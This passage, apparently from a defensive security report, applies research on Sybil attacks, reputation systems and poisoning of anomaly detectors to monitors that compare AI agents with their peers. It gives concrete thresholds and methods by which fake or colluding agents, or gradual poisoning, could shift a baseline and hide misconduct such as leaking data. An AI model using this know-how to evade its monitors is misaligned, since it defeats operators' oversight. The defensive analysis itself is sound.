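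The function is Sybil-proof if nobody can gain by splitting into several accounts and drawing any arrows among them. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, distinguishes two versions. Under a value-Sybil-proof function, none of the attacker's accounts can score higher than the attacker did alone. Under a rank-Sybil-proof function, none can catch up with an account that scored higher than the attacker before the split. No symmetric function is rank-Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones, such as a function that gives every account the same score. According to Loiseau, this holds even if the attacker may add only one account.

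A small graph illustrates the idea of the proof when the attacker may add several accounts. Accounts A and B both trust W, and nobody trusts M. Any useful scoring function ranks W above M. Now M registers three accounts, A′, B′ and W′, and makes A′ and B′ trust W′. Swapping A with A′, B with B′ and W with W′ leaves the graph unchanged, so a symmetric function must give W′, which M controls, the same score as W. The same method works on larger graphs because M can copy all the other accounts and the links between them.

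This result means that a baseline that gives each agent one equal vote is vulnerable. The mean, the median and the MAD depend only on which values occur and how often, not on who supplied them. An attacker needs more accounts to shift the median than to shift the mean, but using the median doesn't make each account more expensive. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) proves that many popular measures of inequality, including the Gini coefficient, are not Sybil-proof either.

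Some functions that start from a trusted node resist Sybil attacks better. Suppose a trusted account S puts 5 units of trust in W and 1 in M. The max-flow rule treats these amounts as capacities and scores each account by the most trust that can flow to it from S, so W scores 5 and M scores 1. If M adds 100 accounts, any trust that reaches them must first pass from S to M, so none can score above 1. Max-flow is therefore value-Sybil-proof, but it is not rank-Sybil-proof because M can lower the score of an account whose trust flows through M. PathRank, which scores an account by its best single path from S, is Sybil-proof in both senses.

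However, these guarantees limit each account's score, while a baseline adds accounts together. M and its 100 extra accounts can each score 1. If the monitor used the scores as votes, M would have 101 votes against W's 5. A monitor therefore needs to limit the attacker's total weight.

### EigenTrust

An algorithm for file-sharing networks comes close to supplying one. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, wanted members to avoid peers that hand out fake files. Each member i first scores every other member j by the number of satisfactory downloads minus the number of unsatisfactory ones, sᵢⱼ. The algorithm then normalises these scores:

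cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σⱼ max(sᵢⱼ, 0).

Each member thus has one unit of trust to hand out, however many ratings it makes. Next, the algorithm weights each member's opinions by how much others trust that member, and repeats this until the scores settle. At every round it also returns a fixed share a of all trust to a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, which act as a trusted seed:

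t⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − a) Cᵀ t⁽ᵏ⁾ + a p,

where t is the list of trust scores, which add up to 1, C is the table of all the cᵢⱼ, and p divides the returned trust among the pre-trusted peers.

In a four-member example, P is pre-trusted and gives all its trust to A. A gives 80% to P and 20% to M, which once sent A a good file. M and N are colluding and give all their trust to each other. If a, the share of trust returned to P each round, is zero, trust moves from A to M and never comes back, so M and N eventually hold all the trust. The table shows what happens when a is above zero.

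| Share returned to P at each round (a) | P | A | M and N together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 41.0% | 32.8% | 26.2% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 31.25% | 6.25% |

The pair's total has a simple form. Let I be the trust that honest members send to the group at each round. A group that sends none back holds a total m that satisfies m = (1 − a)(m + I), so

m = (1 − a) I / a.

The number of accounts does not appear in this formula. If M registers 100 more accounts and honest members rate nobody new, the group's total at a = 0.2 stays at 26.2%. If each account had one vote, the attacker would hold 102 of the 104 votes.

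A monitor could use these scores to weight each agent's contribution to the baseline. In a large fleet with the same proportions, the attacker's 26.2% of the weight would still be enough to hide a jump to 20 writes an hour from the median-based alarm. Raising *a* to 0.5 cuts the attacker's weight to 6.25%, but the pre-trusted agents then supply most of the baseline, so the monitor hardly compares agents with their peers. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a similar trade-off between resisting Sybil identities and doing without trusted parties.

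Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulated networks with 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted. When malicious peers made up 40% of the network and rated only one another, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Honest mistakes alone made 5% of downloads bad. EigenTrust needed the pre-trusted peers, because without them the malicious peers' scores rose sharply.

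Subtler attacks did better. In a network with 53 good peers and 20 malicious ones, the attackers did the most damage when they served genuine files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads fake. They needed fewer genuine uploads when some malicious peers served only genuine files and passed the trust they earned to partners that served fakes. Spreading 5,000 fakes this way took 400 genuine uploads, compared with more than 1,000 when every malicious peer served both. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues likewise report that EigenTrust does poorly against an attack by two kinds of malicious peer.

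EigenTrust also reserved 10% of downloads for peers with no reputation, so that newcomers could earn one. An attacker with thousands of throwaway accounts can fill that pool and keep honest newcomers from being chosen. The algorithm doesn't stop a peer that sends a virus in one of every 100 requests and good files in the rest. An AI agent that leaked data in one task out of 100 would probably keep a good score too.

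*Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (Traupman, 2007) disputes the claim that EigenTrust resists collusion. In its market simulations, an attacker who traded trust back and forth with 50 fake accounts more than doubled its own score. This is consistent with the formula above, which limits the group's total only for a given amount of honest trust, so the attacker can still gain by keeping trust in the group that would otherwise have flowed out. Fake accounts created by a member of the trusted set had, on average, nine times the reputation of those created by others. Starting from trusted nodes is therefore necessary but not sufficient. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for networks whose members do work for one another. In social networks, SybilRank and related methods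 also spread trust from a seed.

### Why newcomers have to pay

When accounts are cheap, a user can also misbehave under one account, abandon it and return under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much this harms everyone else. In their model, players meet in random pairs each period and choose whether to cooperate. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Everyone can see the history of every name. Each period, a share α of players leaves and the same number of new players arrive.

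When names are permanent, players can punish anyone who defected in the last period, and nearly everyone cooperates. A defector who can freely change names escapes punishment by returning as a newcomer. One remedy is for everyone to defect forever after a single defection, but then one malicious player or one accidental defection ends cooperation for the whole community.

A sturdier remedy is for newcomers to "pay their dues". They cooperate with established players, who are free to defect against them some of the time. Changing names then means paying again, so established players have a reason to behave. The average payoff per period comes to about

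1 − α/(2 − α),

or 0.947 when a tenth of the players leave each period. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better, at least for α below 0.3. Distrust of honest newcomers is an unavoidable cost of free names.

The equivalent for a fleet monitor would be to exclude a new agent's behaviour from the baseline until the agent has a long enough clean record. This slows an attacker who registers 318 accounts overnight, but a patient attacker can register them early and wait. The baseline would also be slower to adjust when the fleet grows or its work changes. Many AI agents exist for a single task and would never benefit from a good record, so the record would have to belong to whoever launches them.

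Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a name that each person can get only once in a given community. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity and signs the new name without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. Cooperation then returns to the level possible with permanent names, and members stay anonymous to one another. But the scheme relies on a central authority, as Douceur's result would suggest.

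### Charging for each identity

Friedman and Resnick object to entry fees because people value money differently. If a rich player cares about a dollar one hundredth as much as a poor one does, a fee high enough to deter the rich player from cheating hurts the poor player 100 times as much and may keep that player out. The same applies to agent platforms, where a fee that a hobbyist would notice is negligible to a well-funded attacker.

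Resource burning requires each identity to prove that it has used up some computing power, bandwidth or memory, instead of paying money. Older schemes made honest members do this continually, even when nobody was attacking. Gupta, Saia and Young (2017) designed a protocol that uses more resources as the attacker uses more, and always keeps the attacker's share of identities below one half.

Many methods for reaching agreement among computers need only an honest majority, so the usual target is to keep an attacker's share of identities below one half. A peer baseline needs a much larger honest share. If every identity costs the same to maintain, shares of identities match shares of spending. Honest members together must then spend about three times as much as the attacker to keep it below the 24% that defeats the median-based alarm, and nearly 15 times as much to keep it below the 6.4% that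 defeats the mean and standard deviation.

Kamvar and colleagues suggested another barrier to entry, a puzzle that people can solve and computers cannot. This would not work for a fleet of AI agents, because its honest members are computer programs too.

A platform could also take a deposit for each identity and confiscate it after misconduct. Chitra, Penna and Schneider, in *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, studied such penalties in blockchain networks where participants' deposits back several services. They proved that no confiscation rule can deter both an attacker who keeps some identities out of the attack and one who attacks with several identities at once.

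### Paying for honest reports

A system can try to make honest reports profitable instead of making fake accounts expensive. It usually has no independent record of the truth, so peer prediction pays each reporter according to how well their report predicts what someone else will say.

In an example from Loiseau's slides, half of all products are high quality and give a buyer a good experience 85% of the time. The other half do so 45% of the time. A buyer should expect another buyer of the same product to report a good experience with probability 71% if their own was good and 54% if it was bad. The system treats each buyer's report as the matching prediction and applies a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the prediction gave to the other buyer's actual report. If others report honestly, a buyer minimizes their expected penalty by doing the same, and the penalty then averages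 about 0.63.

However, if all buyers agree to say "good" whatever happened, each pays only 0.34. Loiseau calls this equilibrium less likely than the honest one. That may be true of strangers, but colluders would choose it because they would pay less. Not every buyer has to take part. If the system picks the other buyer at random and about 20% of buyers always say "good", an independent buyer with a bad experience does better by lying too.

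Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings studied how far better payments can solve this when some or all reporters collude. One of their methods is to compare each report with several others at once, which makes it possible to stop rewarding unanimity. Suppose four buyers report on each product in the example, and the system pays each of them as follows:

| Of the other three, how many say "good" | Payment for "good" | Payment for "bad" |
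|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0 | $0.10 |
| 2 | $1.00 | $0 |
| 1 | $0 | $1.30 |
| 0 | $0.10 | $0 |

Honesty is still each buyer's best choice when the others are honest, and earns about 38 cents on average. If all four always say "good", they now earn nothing, and any one of them can gain 10 cents by answering differently.

This protection depends on each buyer keeping its own money. If one party owns all four accounts, it can report one "good" and three "bad" every time and collect $4.00, compared with about $1.50 for reporting honestly. No adjustment of the payments can fix this, because they can depend only on the reports, and a party that controls all the reports will submit whichever combination pays most, true or not. Even a party that owns two of the four accounts can gain by lying under these payments. After two good experiences, it expects a total of 80 cents for reporting "bad" twice and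 62 cents for telling the truth.

Partial collusion is easier to resist because some reports remain outside the group's control. If the system compares every report only with reports from a trusted seed, colluders cannot improve their payments by agreeing with one another. The remaining task is to keep the seed's members honest and make sure they see the same things as everyone else.

### From accounts to AI agents

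A company that runs its own fleet can be the central authority that Douceur's argument requires. It creates every agent's credentials, so it can give each agent exactly one identity and nobody outside can register 318 more. But it has to control who can issue credentials, because an agent with permission to launch other agents or create service accounts can multiply its own share of the baseline. The company would have to count any agents or accounts created this way as part of the agent that created them.

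Certified identities limit how many names one party can have, but not how many parties are bad. If a planted document corrupts 300 agents in a fleet of 1,000, 30% of the fleet is contaminated even though every credential is valid. The same is true if 300 registered agents start to collude. Cheng and Friedman's result concerns a single attacker who creates many identities, so a rule that passes their test may still fail against many real agents acting together.

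A shared model causes a different problem. Douceur wanted distinct identities so that a network could give the same job to several computers and one bad computer could not spoil the result. Separate credentials do not provide this redundancy if one fault affects all the agents that hold them. Because such agents vary together, a reliable baseline depends more on the number of different models, instructions and data sources in the fleet than on the number of credentials.

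Douceur's original problem returns on a platform where many companies bring their own agents. Each company can certify its agents, but one that wants to move the baseline has every reason to certify too many. If agents carried signed proof of which company they belong to, the platform could count companies instead of agents, and a company would gain nothing by launching another 300 agents. An attacker could then set up more companies, but would have to register each one and pass the platform's checks. That probably costs much more than opening an account, but there are also far fewer companies than agents. If ten companies have equal weight in the baseline, one dishonest company supplies 10% of it, which is more than enough to defeat an alarm based on the mean and standard deviation.

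## Experiments on anomaly detectors trained on poisoned data

Several teams have poisoned a detector's training data and counted the attacks it then missed, to measure how easily an attacker can mislead a monitor that keeps learning. One detector missed half of all attacks after three weeks of small weekly changes to its training data. Another resisted every full-strength attack that researchers tried, but a year later the same researchers got most of their attacks past a similar detector.

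### Poisoning a monitor of internet traffic

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested a detector for unusual surges of traffic in a large network. Their data came from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main sites and 144 routes between them. The attacker wants to flood a victim with traffic along one of these routes without raising an alarm.

The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. In Abilene, four directions capture most of the normal variation. The detector splits each new measurement y, the list of traffic volumes on all the links, into a part that lies along those directions and a remainder

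r = (I − VVᵀ)(y − μ),

where μ is the average measurement, I the identity matrix and V a matrix with the four directions as its columns. It raises an alarm when the squared length of r passes a threshold. Every week it retrains on the previous week's data, leaving out whatever it flagged.

PCA is vulnerable because it treats any direction with a lot of variation as normal. Suppose a network has two unrelated routes, A and B, whose traffic has standard deviations of 10 and 2, and the detector keeps only the direction with the most variation. It keeps A, so a surge of 20 on B goes entirely into the remainder. If an attacker adds irregular junk traffic to B until its standard deviation exceeds 10, the detector keeps B instead, and the same surge leaves no remainder.

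Rubinstein and colleagues call this junk traffic "chaff". They simulated a flood on every route in every five-minute window of a test week and averaged the share the detector missed.

| Poisoning before the flood | Extra traffic on the attacked links | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.67% |
| One week, attacker sees only its own entry link | 10% | 28% |
| One week, attacker sees all links and future traffic | 10% | 38% |
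| One week, attacker sees all links and future traffic | 30% | Over 90% |
| Three weeks of gradual increase | 5% more each week | 50% |
| Three weeks of gradual increase | 15% more each week | Over 70% |

The attacker who sees only one link adds chaff when traffic on that link is above average, and adds more the higher the traffic is. An attacker who adds chaff at random times does worse. The all-seeing attacker, which is deliberately unrealistic, could add chaff anywhere in the network, but its best strategy is to add it only on the links of the route it plans to flood. When the one-link attacker added 20% extra traffic, the detector did little better than guessing. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), by the same team, had already shown that 4% extra traffic was enough to double the miss rate, and that keeping more principal components did not help.

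The gradual attack is harder to notice. When the chaff grew by 5% a week or less, the detector flagged about 5% of it. When the chaff grew by 15% a week, the detector flagged much more at first, but after a month it had retrained on enough undetected chaff that its rejection rate fell to the same low level. Three weeks of 5% growth compound to about 16%, a little less than the roughly 18% that the one-week attack needs for the same miss rate. Spreading the attack over several weeks therefore seems to help the attacker mainly because no single step looks suspicious.

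Rubinstein and colleagues used simulated traffic for the weekly tests because Abilene's real traffic changed so much over six months that PCA did not work consistently from one week to the next. They chose steady traffic as the easy case for the detector. With real traffic, the detector would also have to distinguish poisoning from legitimate changes.

### What ANTIDOTE recovers, and what it costs

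The team's defence, also called ANTIDOTE, keeps the detector's structure but replaces two fragile statistics. It measures variation with the MAD instead of the variance and centres the data on the geometric median instead of the mean. It then searches over angles for the directions with the largest MAD. This kind of estimate has the same breakdown point as the MAD.

The original formula for the alarm threshold assumes that the remainders follow a bell curve, but they have longer tails. With the robust directions, the formula set the threshold far too low, which would have caused many false alarms. ANTIDOTE instead uses the median and MAD of the remainders to fit a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. Operators who make one part of a monitor robust should therefore recalibrate the rest.

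Rubinstein and colleagues report that, on clean data, ANTIDOTE's rates of missed attacks and false alarms differed insignificantly from those of ordinary PCA. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reports that with 10% chaff, the trade-off between detection and false alarms got much worse for PCA and only slightly worse for ANTIDOTE. ANTIDOTE protected nearly all routes, but not equally. Even before any poisoning, PCA was consistently weak on the two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles, and both methods were moderately weak on one route at Washington. For a fleet of agents, this suggests testing a robust monitor separately for each kind of misconduct, since it can perform well on average but still detect one kind poorly.

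### Frog-boiling in network coordinates

Network coordinate systems are a closer parallel to a fleet of agents, because their members evaluate one another. Such a system gives each computer a position on an imaginary map, where the distance between two computers predicts how long a message takes to travel between them. Computers can then choose nearby partners without contacting everyone first. The file-sharing program Vuze used such a system. Each computer sets its position from the delays it measures and the positions its peers report, so a peer that falsifies either can distort the map.

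In 2007 two groups independently proposed outlier filters against such lies. A computer compares each report with what its peers have been reporting and rejects those that differ too much. In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues got past this kind of filter by repeatedly lying in the same direction, with each lie small enough to pass as ordinary error. The name, like that of Rubinstein and colleagues' gradual attack, comes from the folk tale that a frog will stay in water that heats slowly enough.

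A simplified calculation shows why the filter fails. Suppose each honest computer moves to the average of the positions its peers report, and its filter accepts any position within 3 units of that average. Attackers make up 10% of the peers and always claim a position 2 units above the honest average. The average then rises by 0.2 units per round. After 100 rounds the honest computers have moved 20 units, although the attackers' claimed positions were never more than 2 units from the honest average. The drift accumulates because the attackers' errors are always in the same direction, so they don't cancel out as honest errors largely do.

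This is much worse than Kloft and Laskov's ceiling for a moving average, which would limit a 10% attacker to a third of a unit. In the simplified coordinate system the honest computers move too, so nothing pulls the average back. Agents whose output depends mainly on incoming work should behave more like Kloft and Laskov's honest data, while agents that read and imitate one another's work could drift like the coordinates.

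In a real system, measured delays between honest computers limit some of these changes. They cannot keep the map fully in place, because delays also change for innocent reasons, such as congestion, and a filter that uses only the delay measurements cannot distinguish these causes from an attack. Trusted landmark computers help, but malicious peers may still be able to make themselves look closer to a victim than they are.

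### Industrial sensors: resistance, then a reversal

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion about detectors in industrial plants. Their detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error means the input does not resemble the training data. They used records of seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks at SWaT, a small water treatment plant built for security research in Singapore.

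The attacker controls a sensor and falsifies its readings, for example by reporting a low water level until the tank overflows. The attacker knows everything about the detector and its retraining schedule. The detector retrains only on data it did not flag. The attacker feeds in false readings that move step by step towards the planned attack, and takes smaller steps whenever one raises an alarm. The attack succeeds only if the detector accepts the final attack readings and raises no alarms on clean validation data, which are records of normal operation kept out of training.

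None of the ten attacks succeeded at full size, but four succeeded when the researchers shrank them. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of these, and halving the alarm threshold stopped the fourth. In tests on an artificial wave between −1 and 1, hiding a shift of 0.4 took more poisoned samples than there were training samples. Larger shifts always raised an alarm, either on the poison itself or on clean data.

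A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) reported the opposite result for the same kind of detector and the same plant, in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. They simulated seven of the SWaT attacks, each with one falsified sensor. When the detector's input covered two time steps, the simpler of their two methods hid all seven attacks with 1 to 11 poisoned samples. When the input covered 10, 20 or 30 steps, the method still hid six of the seven, although it sometimes needed more than 30 samples. Two attacks that had failed in 2020 against a model of four sensors succeeded against a model of the same four, one after a single poisoned sample and the other after two.

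The two papers measure size differently, which probably explains part of the reversal. For the recorded attacks in the 2020 paper, size meant how far the false reading lay outside the sensor's normal range. In the 2021 paper, it meant how far the false reading lay from the true one, so even a large difference could stay within the normal range. Both papers found false readings within that range easier to hide. For the 2021 paper, the researchers also changed the network's output layer and trained it to a smaller error. The 2021 paper is the better guide to what a capable attacker can do, and the 2020 result should not reassure anyone whose detector must accept a wide range of normal values.

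Kravchik and colleagues also measured three defences in 2021:

- **A lower alarm threshold.** This forced the attacker to use more poison and made some attacks impossible. Their main tests used a threshold of 0.2, but on the SWaT data it could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms.
- **Longer sequences.** Going from 1 time step to 40 made poisoning harder, and lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, only from 0.846 to 0.824.
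- **Two detectors at once.** On artificial signals, hiding a shift of 0.5 took 8 poisoned samples against a detector with short sequences and 5 against one with longer sequences. It took 62 when either could raise the alarm.

The two-detector result is promising for agent fleets, because an attacker has to find behaviour that both detectors will learn to treat as normal. But it comes from one pair of detectors on artificial data, and the attack eventually succeeded.

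Those tests replayed recorded data, so the plant could not react to the false readings. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) also used a simulated chemical plant whose controllers do react. These reactions make poisoning harder because they can weaken an attack or make it more visible. Something similar might happen in a company if customers complain about a sudden increase in emails.

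### Why some detectors resist better

PCA is easy to poison because it models the directions in which data vary most, and an attacker can easily add variation. A small autoencoder is less flexible. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that theirs had just enough parameters to represent the links between sensors, so it could not learn a false reading without getting worse at reconstructing true ones. Pooria Madani and Natalija Vlajic also compared the two types of detector in *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* and found that contaminated training data harmed the autoencoder less. However, the 2021 results show that choosing an autoencoder is not enough to protect against poisoning.

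How far an attacker can shift a measurement without contradicting other data probably matters more. Traffic on a network route can double for many legitimate reasons. The level in a water tank depends on how much flows in and out, so a false level conflicts with the flow sensor readings. An AI agent's writes to outside systems seem closer to network traffic, since an agent can usually send more emails without anything else having to change. An operator could limit the attacker by choosing measures that tie the agent's behaviour to something it does not control, such as emails sent per customer request received. The attacker would then have to fake the requests too.

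### Checking each update against clean data

The experiments also differ in what the poisoned detector had to get right. The PCA detector excluded data it had flagged from retraining, but its flagging became less accurate as the poisoning went on. In the plant experiments, an attack also counted as a failure if the retrained detector raised alarms on the clean validation data. An operator could use the same check as a safeguard by testing every updated baseline on a fixed set of clean data before using it.

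The obvious version of this check looks for extra false alarms, which works well against an attacker who wants to make the monitor useless. In *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, Rubinstein made a spam filter, which learns from labelled examples, block 40% of legitimate messages by controlling 1% of its training messages. Testing the filter on known good mail would reveal this immediately. Nelson's thesis describes a related defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which excludes training messages that make the filter worse.

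But an attacker who wants to hide bad behaviour may cause fewer false alarms. As Rubinstein and colleagues added chaff, PCA's detection rate and false alarm rate both fell. False alarms also fall in the running example, where a clean record of 1,000 honest agents should produce about 32 alarms a day. If 1.3% of the fleet moves to 20 writes an hour, a monitor that uses the mean and standard deviation raises its threshold from 16 to about 17, and the clean record produces 6 alarms a day. If 6.4% move, the threshold reaches 20, and the record produces about one alarm every five months. An operator should therefore investigate an update that causes unusually few alarms on clean data as well as one that causes too many.

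Keeping examples of bad behaviour alongside the clean ones also helps. If the old baseline flagged an agent making 20 writes an hour and the new one does not, the operator can hold back the update until somebody explains the change.

The check has two weaknesses. First, an attacker who knows the validation data can adjust the poison to pass. When poisoning caused alarms on clean data, Kravchik and Shabtai's attacker mixed clean samples into the poison until the alarms stopped. Operators should therefore keep the validation data secret. Second, the validation data go out of date. Kravchik and colleagues cite a comparison of two datasets from one industrial testbed, in which ordinary change had made a detector trained on the older dataset useless. To replace the validation data, an operator must decide again which behaviour is clean, when the fleet may already be contaminated.

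### One attacker in a stream, many agents in a fleet

Most of these experiments involve one attacker who adds false data to an otherwise clean stream. Rubinstein and colleagues poisoned one route at a time, and Kravchik and colleagues left attacks on several sensors to future work. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that poisoning would be easier for a spread-out attacker, who could watch and influence more links. If so, the miss rates they measured understate what a coordinated group could do. None of the experiments measured the miss rate when 10% or 30% of a peer group changes together.

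The poison in these tests is also harmless chaff, which the attacker sends while the detector is learning and stops sending when the flood begins. An agent's actions usually have real effects. If agents shift a baseline by sending out customer records, the harm starts on the first day, and an operator may learn of it from customers before the monitor has adapted. An attacker can avoid this by having its agents make harmless extra writes first, which is closer to what the experiments tested.

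Frog-boiling involves many peers that judge one another, but the attackers change only their reports. Smart electricity meters are another fleet-like case. Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh (2022) point out in *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks* that every meter must be physically registered with a utility. An attacker therefore cannot invent new meters and has to corrupt real ones or their readings. An attacker would face much the same constraint in a company that issues credentials to all its agents.

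The experimenters also always knew which data were honest. When a model update changes the behaviour of a whole fleet, defenders have no such labels, and some of the new behaviour may be both genuine and unwanted. A miss rate measured on steady traffic is weak evidence of how a monitor would handle such an update.

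## Field tests of finding fake accounts through the network of trust

An operator that cannot certify its members can still study who trusts whom. Fake accounts can link to one another freely, but a link to an honest person needs that person's consent. Links between fake and honest accounts, known as attack links, should therefore be scarce. If they are, trust that starts at an honest account and spreads only a short distance will rarely reach the fakes.

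Tests of these methods on real social networks have given mixed results. At Tuenti, a Spanish network, about 90% of the accounts that one method ranked lowest were fake, compared with 5% of the accounts that users reported. On Renren, a Chinese network, most fake accounts had no links to one another but many links to real users. In a simulation of that pattern, five methods did worse than chance.

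### Limiting fakes by their links

Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) used the idea in *SybilGuard*, a test that any member of a network can run on any other without a central authority. Each account starts a route that follows links from account to account. At each account, a fixed table matches the link the route arrived by to the link it leaves by. One member accepts another if their routes cross. Honest members' routes usually cross because they spread widely through the same well-connected region.

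A fake's route can enter that region only over an attack link. Because the tables are fixed, all routes that enter over the same attack link follow the same path from there and differ only in how many steps remain. If routes are w steps long, fewer than w different routes can enter over each attack link, and honest accounts register only one identity per route. The attacker therefore gets fewer than w accepted fakes per attack link, however many accounts it opens.

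In a simulated network with a million honest members, this came to nearly 2,000 fakes per attack link, so about 500 attack links would let the fakes outnumber the honest members. *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, cut the figure to about 10. It replaced the long route with many short ones and compared only the last link of each. Short routes are enough because of the birthday paradox. If a network has a million links and two members each sample 1,000 of them at random, they have about a 63% chance of sharing at least one, and further samples raise that chance.

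Short routes are also less likely to reach fake accounts. With n honest members and g attack links, a route of w steps from a random honest member crosses an attack link with probability at most gw/n. For 1,000 attack links and a million honest members, this bound is 2% for a 20-step route, but for a 2,000-step route it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

For a monitor with a million honest agents in its peer group, an attacker would need about 318,000 accepted fakes to evade the median-based alarm. Getting that many accepted takes about 160 attack links under SybilGuard and 32,000 under SybilLimit. Both figures assume that the honest region is "fast mixing", meaning that a random walk's position soon stops depending on where it started. Yu and colleagues checked this on three real networks and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough, but later measurements on other networks found slower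 mixing.

### SybilRank on a small network

SybilRank suits a company that can see its whole network. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, designed it to rank accounts by how likely they are to be fake, so that staff can start inspecting at the bottom of the list. Staff first verify a few accounts by hand and divide a fixed amount of trust among them. In each round, every account splits all its trust equally among its neighbours:

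Tᵢ(v) = Σ Tᵢ₋₁(u) / deg(u),

where Tᵢ(v) is the trust of account v after round i, the sum runs over v's neighbours u, and deg(u) is the number of links u has. The process stops after a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the number of accounts. SybilRank then divides each account's trust by its number of links and ranks the results.

An example by Cao and colleagues has five honest accounts, H1 to H5, and four fakes, F1 to F4. H1 is linked to H2, H3 and H5; H4 to H2 and H3; and H3 to H5. Every pair of fakes is linked except F1 and F4. The only attack link joins H4 to F1. H1 and H2 are the trusted seeds and start with 324 units of trust each.

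| Account | Links | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Trust per link after round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 3 | 324 | 162 | 144 | 131 | 43.7 |
| H2 | 2 | 324 | 108 | 108 | 93 | 46.5 |
| H3 | 3 | 0 | 108 | 162 | 144 | 48.0 |
| H4 | 3 | 0 | 162 | 90 | 90 | 30.0 |
| H5 | 2 | 0 | 108 | 90 | 92 | 46.0 |
| F1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 54 | 54 | 18.0 |
| F2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 5.3 |
| F3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 5.3 |
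| F4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6.0 |

Trust first reaches the fakes in round 2, when H4 splits its 162 units three ways and sends 54 to F1. After round 4, every honest account still ranks above every fake. But if the rounds continued indefinitely, all nine accounts would end up with 27 units per link and the ranking would be useless. The fakes' share of all trust would rise from 15% to 46%, because in the long run a group's share of trust depends only on its share of the links. An attacker can raise that share by freely adding links among its own accounts. Stopping early limits how much trust reaches the fakes through the single attack link.

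EigenTrust, by contrast, returns some trust to the seed in every round, which favours accounts close to the seed. In a simulation with 10,000 honest accounts, it gave more than 9,400 of them scores that Cao and colleagues could not distinguish from the scores of fake accounts.

SybilRank guarantees that if an attacker places g attack links at random in a fast-mixing network of n accounts, at most O(g log n) fakes outrank honest accounts. The bound per attack link is therefore roughly proportional to log n, regardless of how many fakes the attacker creates. The random placement matters because all six methods that Cao and colleagues compared became less accurate when the attacker put its links close to the seed, though SybilRank suffered least. Accuracy also falls as the number of attack links grows. When 5,000 fakes had 1,500 links to a sample of 10,000 Facebook accounts, a random honest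 account outranked a random fake only 70% of the time.

### The deployment at Tuenti

Tuenti employed 14 people full time to inspect suspicious accounts. It received about 12,000 reports of abusive accounts a day, and only about 5% of the reported accounts were fake. Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on an August 2011 snapshot of the network, ranking 11.2 million accounts. They first used an algorithm to find communities of closely linked users, then inspected about 100 accounts spread across those communities and used the ones that passed as the seed. They also set aside very new accounts and removed links from accounts with an extremely large number of friends.

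All of the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake. The team then inspected 100 random accounts from each block of 50,000, working up from the bottom. All 100 in the lowest block were fake, and the share of fakes across the lowest 200,000 accounts was about 90%. Above that, the share dropped abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%. The team estimated that staff could find about 180,000 fakes in 570 hours of inspection, while finding as many through user reports would take 10,300 hours.

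The 90% comes from a random sample of 400 accounts, so its sampling error is about 3 percentage points. The number of fakes SybilRank missed is much harder to estimate, because Tuenti kept its estimate of the total confidential and the 200,000 accounts were less than 2% of those ranked. Cao and colleagues attribute the sharp drop to fakes that had made friends with many real users and so ranked high. They ran no other method on Tuenti. Since 80% of the lowest 50,000 accounts had ten friends or fewer, a much simpler rule might have caught a large share of them.

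A later system called Íntegro, which also ran at Tuenti, predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and gives their links less weight (*Integro*). Boshmaf (2016) reports that it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank. Because precision cannot exceed 100%, a tenfold gain is possible only in parts of the ranking where SybilRank's precision was 10% or less.

### Renren's fakes did not cluster

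Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, studied 667,723 fake accounts that Renren had caught over several years. At least 70% had no link to any other fake. The rest formed 7,094 clusters, nearly all with fewer than ten members. The largest cluster contained 63,541 fakes, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9,848,881 links to real users (attack links), or about 155 attack links per fake. A limit of ten accepted fakes per attack link would not have excluded any fakes in this cluster.

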